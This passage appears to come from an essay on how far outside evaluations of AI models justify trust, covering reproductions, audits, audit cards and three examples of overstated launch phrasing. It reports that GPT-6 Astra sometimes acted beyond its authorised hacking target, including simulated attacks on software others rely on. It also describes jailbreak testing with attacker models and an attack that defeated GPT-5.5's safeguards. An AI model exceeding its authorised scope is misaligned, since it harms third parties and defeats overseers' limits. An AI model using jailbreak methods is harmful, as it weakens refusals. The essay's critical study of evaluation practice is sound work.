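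Five reviewers who read the same company record are less likely than a single reviewer to misread it, but the 10% chance that the record misleads them stays the same. METR's March 2026 review repeated Anthropic's miscount of its staff survey, and four more reviewers with the same report would probably have repeated it. A developer that can afford five reviewers would do better to hire two and pay three other people to compare the record with the logs, the saved answers and what staff remember.

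The same applies to reproduction. Five teams that rerun one set of tasks have five chances to notice a faulty grader, but all five rely on the original choice of tasks.

### Whether any outside look is better than none

Defenders of partial checks argue that some outside scrutiny is better than none, and they are right when it comes to the company's own decisions. Outsiders often find problems that insiders missed, partly because they have no wish to see the system pass. Barrett and colleagues mention an external review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A person involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset.

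OpenAI tested its recently launched GPT-6 Astra on difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether it would go beyond the authorised target. According to the company's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model never did, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so 48% of the time. The UK's AISI ran its own tests, and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum, reports that Astra still took actions outside its task in a minority of cases, even when the instructions made the limits explicit. Some of these actions were simulated attacks on software that other people rely on. The two findings come from different tests and don't contradict each other. A second team that reran OpenAI's test would probably have found close to 0% again.

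A partial check can leave the public worse off than no check if people misread it. Suppose a hospital will adopt a model only if it is at least 90% confident in the developer's safety claim. With no outside check, the hospital correctly estimates a 55% chance that the claim is true and declines. A successful reproduction should raise that estimate only to 57%, so the hospital should still decline. But if it treats the reproduction as evidence for all four links, it arrives at 96% and adopts the model.

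News coverage can encourage this mistake. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, greeted Astra's launch with "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* described the capability claims as "not marketing alone" and cited Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games run by an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation. Success at these games is evidence about one kind of ability, but a reader could easily conclude that the foundation had confirmed Brockman's much broader claim.

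### Whether reputation is enough

An examiner who signs a careless report may lose future work and the respect of colleagues. That risk helps protect readers, who currently have few other safeguards. Experts interviewed for *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) said that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by their impressions of past work and reputation.

A good reputation makes it more likely that examiners did their own part well, but it gives no reason to trust the parts they didn't do. Even if a famous laboratory reran the 200 tasks flawlessly, the total in the first calculation would be at most 0.58. A mistake also damages an examiner's reputation only if somebody discovers it, and for a claim about catastrophic risk, that may happen too late or never. The public often reads the developer's account, which may mention only that the examiner took part, even when the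 examiner's report carefully describes its limits.

### Whether a deep enough audit includes the rest

This objection is correct in principle. An auditor could rerun the test, ask specialists whether the tasks measure the skill, and commission a trial with new users. An audit that did all this and reported on each part would justify confidence in all four links.

An audit that contained a reproduction, a review and an external validation would deserve confidence because of those checks, but the word "audit" on a report's cover doesn't show whether they were done. Even Brundage and colleagues accept that an individual audit may concentrate on particular areas, and they ask only that audits as a whole cover everything. Readers therefore have to check which of the three each audit contains.

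When a reader compares two audits of the same question, their assurance levels matter more than their labels, because the level shows how far each auditor relied on the company's own claims.

But a level covers only the links that the auditor examined. Even the best possible audit of whether the company's practices were as described would raise only that link, from 0.90 to 1, and so raise the total from 0.55 to 0.61. Moderately good evidence that the test is valid would raise the total more, even though it would come with no level. Readers need to know which links the examiner tested and how thoroughly.

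### What evaluation reports leave out

Most reports don't give readers this information. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it described nine aspects of the work. The scores measured only openness, so a report could get full marks for disclosing that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why.

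| What the report describes | Reports that do so, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Limits of the evaluation | 18 |
| Assumptions behind it | 12 |
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Access, computing power or time available | 7 |
| Review before publication | 4 |
| How the organisation chose its evaluators, conflicts of interest or contract terms | 3 |
| What change would make the results out of date | 0 |

Even the three reports that covered selection and contracts mostly described the people hired to provide a human comparison, not the evaluators. On average, the reports scored highest on describing their limitations (1.30 out of 2) and lowest on describing the integrity of the process (0.15). Overall scores for four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so company policy alone doesn't explain the differences.

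Rules and official guidance had similar gaps. Of 21 laws, policies and other frameworks, 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the process and 2 about evaluators' access and resources. The scoring was coarse and the sample small, and some evaluators have since become more open. Still, readers need the omitted information to judge how much an outside check is worth.

Staufer and colleagues propose that each evaluation come with an audit card, a checklist with six headings: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how, with what access and resources, how the integrity of the process was protected, and who reviewed it. The card also records assumptions, limitations and the reasons for the main choices. It can be a section of a system card. Staufer and colleagues use "audit" for any formal evaluation of a model, so a test could have an audit card even if no independent auditor had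 seen it.

METR's report on GPT-5 shows that the heading about contracts is easy to fill in. A note at the top says that METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the text, so readers can allow for the possibility that OpenAI removed something.

The missing expiry conditions matter because developers change their systems after outsiders test them. AISI found an attack that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards against help with hacking, and OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the final configuration blocked every verified severe attack, but AISI could not verify that configuration. AISI did test GPT-5.5's safeguards, but saying so doesn't describe the safeguards customers received.

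The audit card lacks one thing that the argument in this section calls for, which is a plain list of the links nobody tested. For a reproduction in the 12% example, an accurate statement might read:

A second team reran the developer's 200 tasks on the released model, using the developer's software, and counted 25 correct answers, compared with 24 in the original run. The team did not examine whether the tasks measure the dangerous skill or how the model performs in real use, and it saw no company records. The developer paid for the work and had the right to block publication. The result applies only to this version of the model.

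It is longer than "independently verified", but it would fit in a footnote.

### Three published phrases, rewritten

OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6 Astra contains several phrases that are defensible but invite readers to believe too much.

The announcement says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A footnote explains that OpenAI used its own harness, with two settings changed "to better match real-world performance". Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, reports the score with the standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models. OpenAI's version retains the model's hidden reasoning between steps. It would be more accurate to say that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with the standard one. OpenAI's settings may be closer to real use, but that is a claim about external validity, and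 the footnote gives no evidence for it.

The second phrase concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites offline tests and "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" as evidence that Astra resists them much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one comparison, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had attacker models write prompts intended to defeat its earlier models, then gave those prompts to Astra and its predecessors. The card acknowledges that the older models were bound to do worse. A second test is better evidence, because it used attackers that adapt over several turns and that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

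The phrase also doesn't make clear what the outsiders contributed. People who search one model for weaknesses help its developer fix them, but they can't show that it resists attacks better than another model unless they attack both equally hard. OpenAI could have written: "In our own tests, Astra resisted more jailbreaks than Sol, although we designed some of the attacks to defeat earlier models. Outside testers also looked for jailbreaks, and we worked to fix the weaknesses found."

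The third phrase, "We independently evaluated all Claude models", is in a footnote about a medical benchmark. OpenAI has elsewhere used "independent evaluations" for work in which outside teams apply their own methods, but here it means that OpenAI tested a competitor's models itself. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, graded the answers, and when Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, Claude Opus 5 answered in its place. OpenAI could have written "We ran the Claude models ourselves and graded them with GPT-5.4", which is about as short and makes clear that a competitor did the testing.
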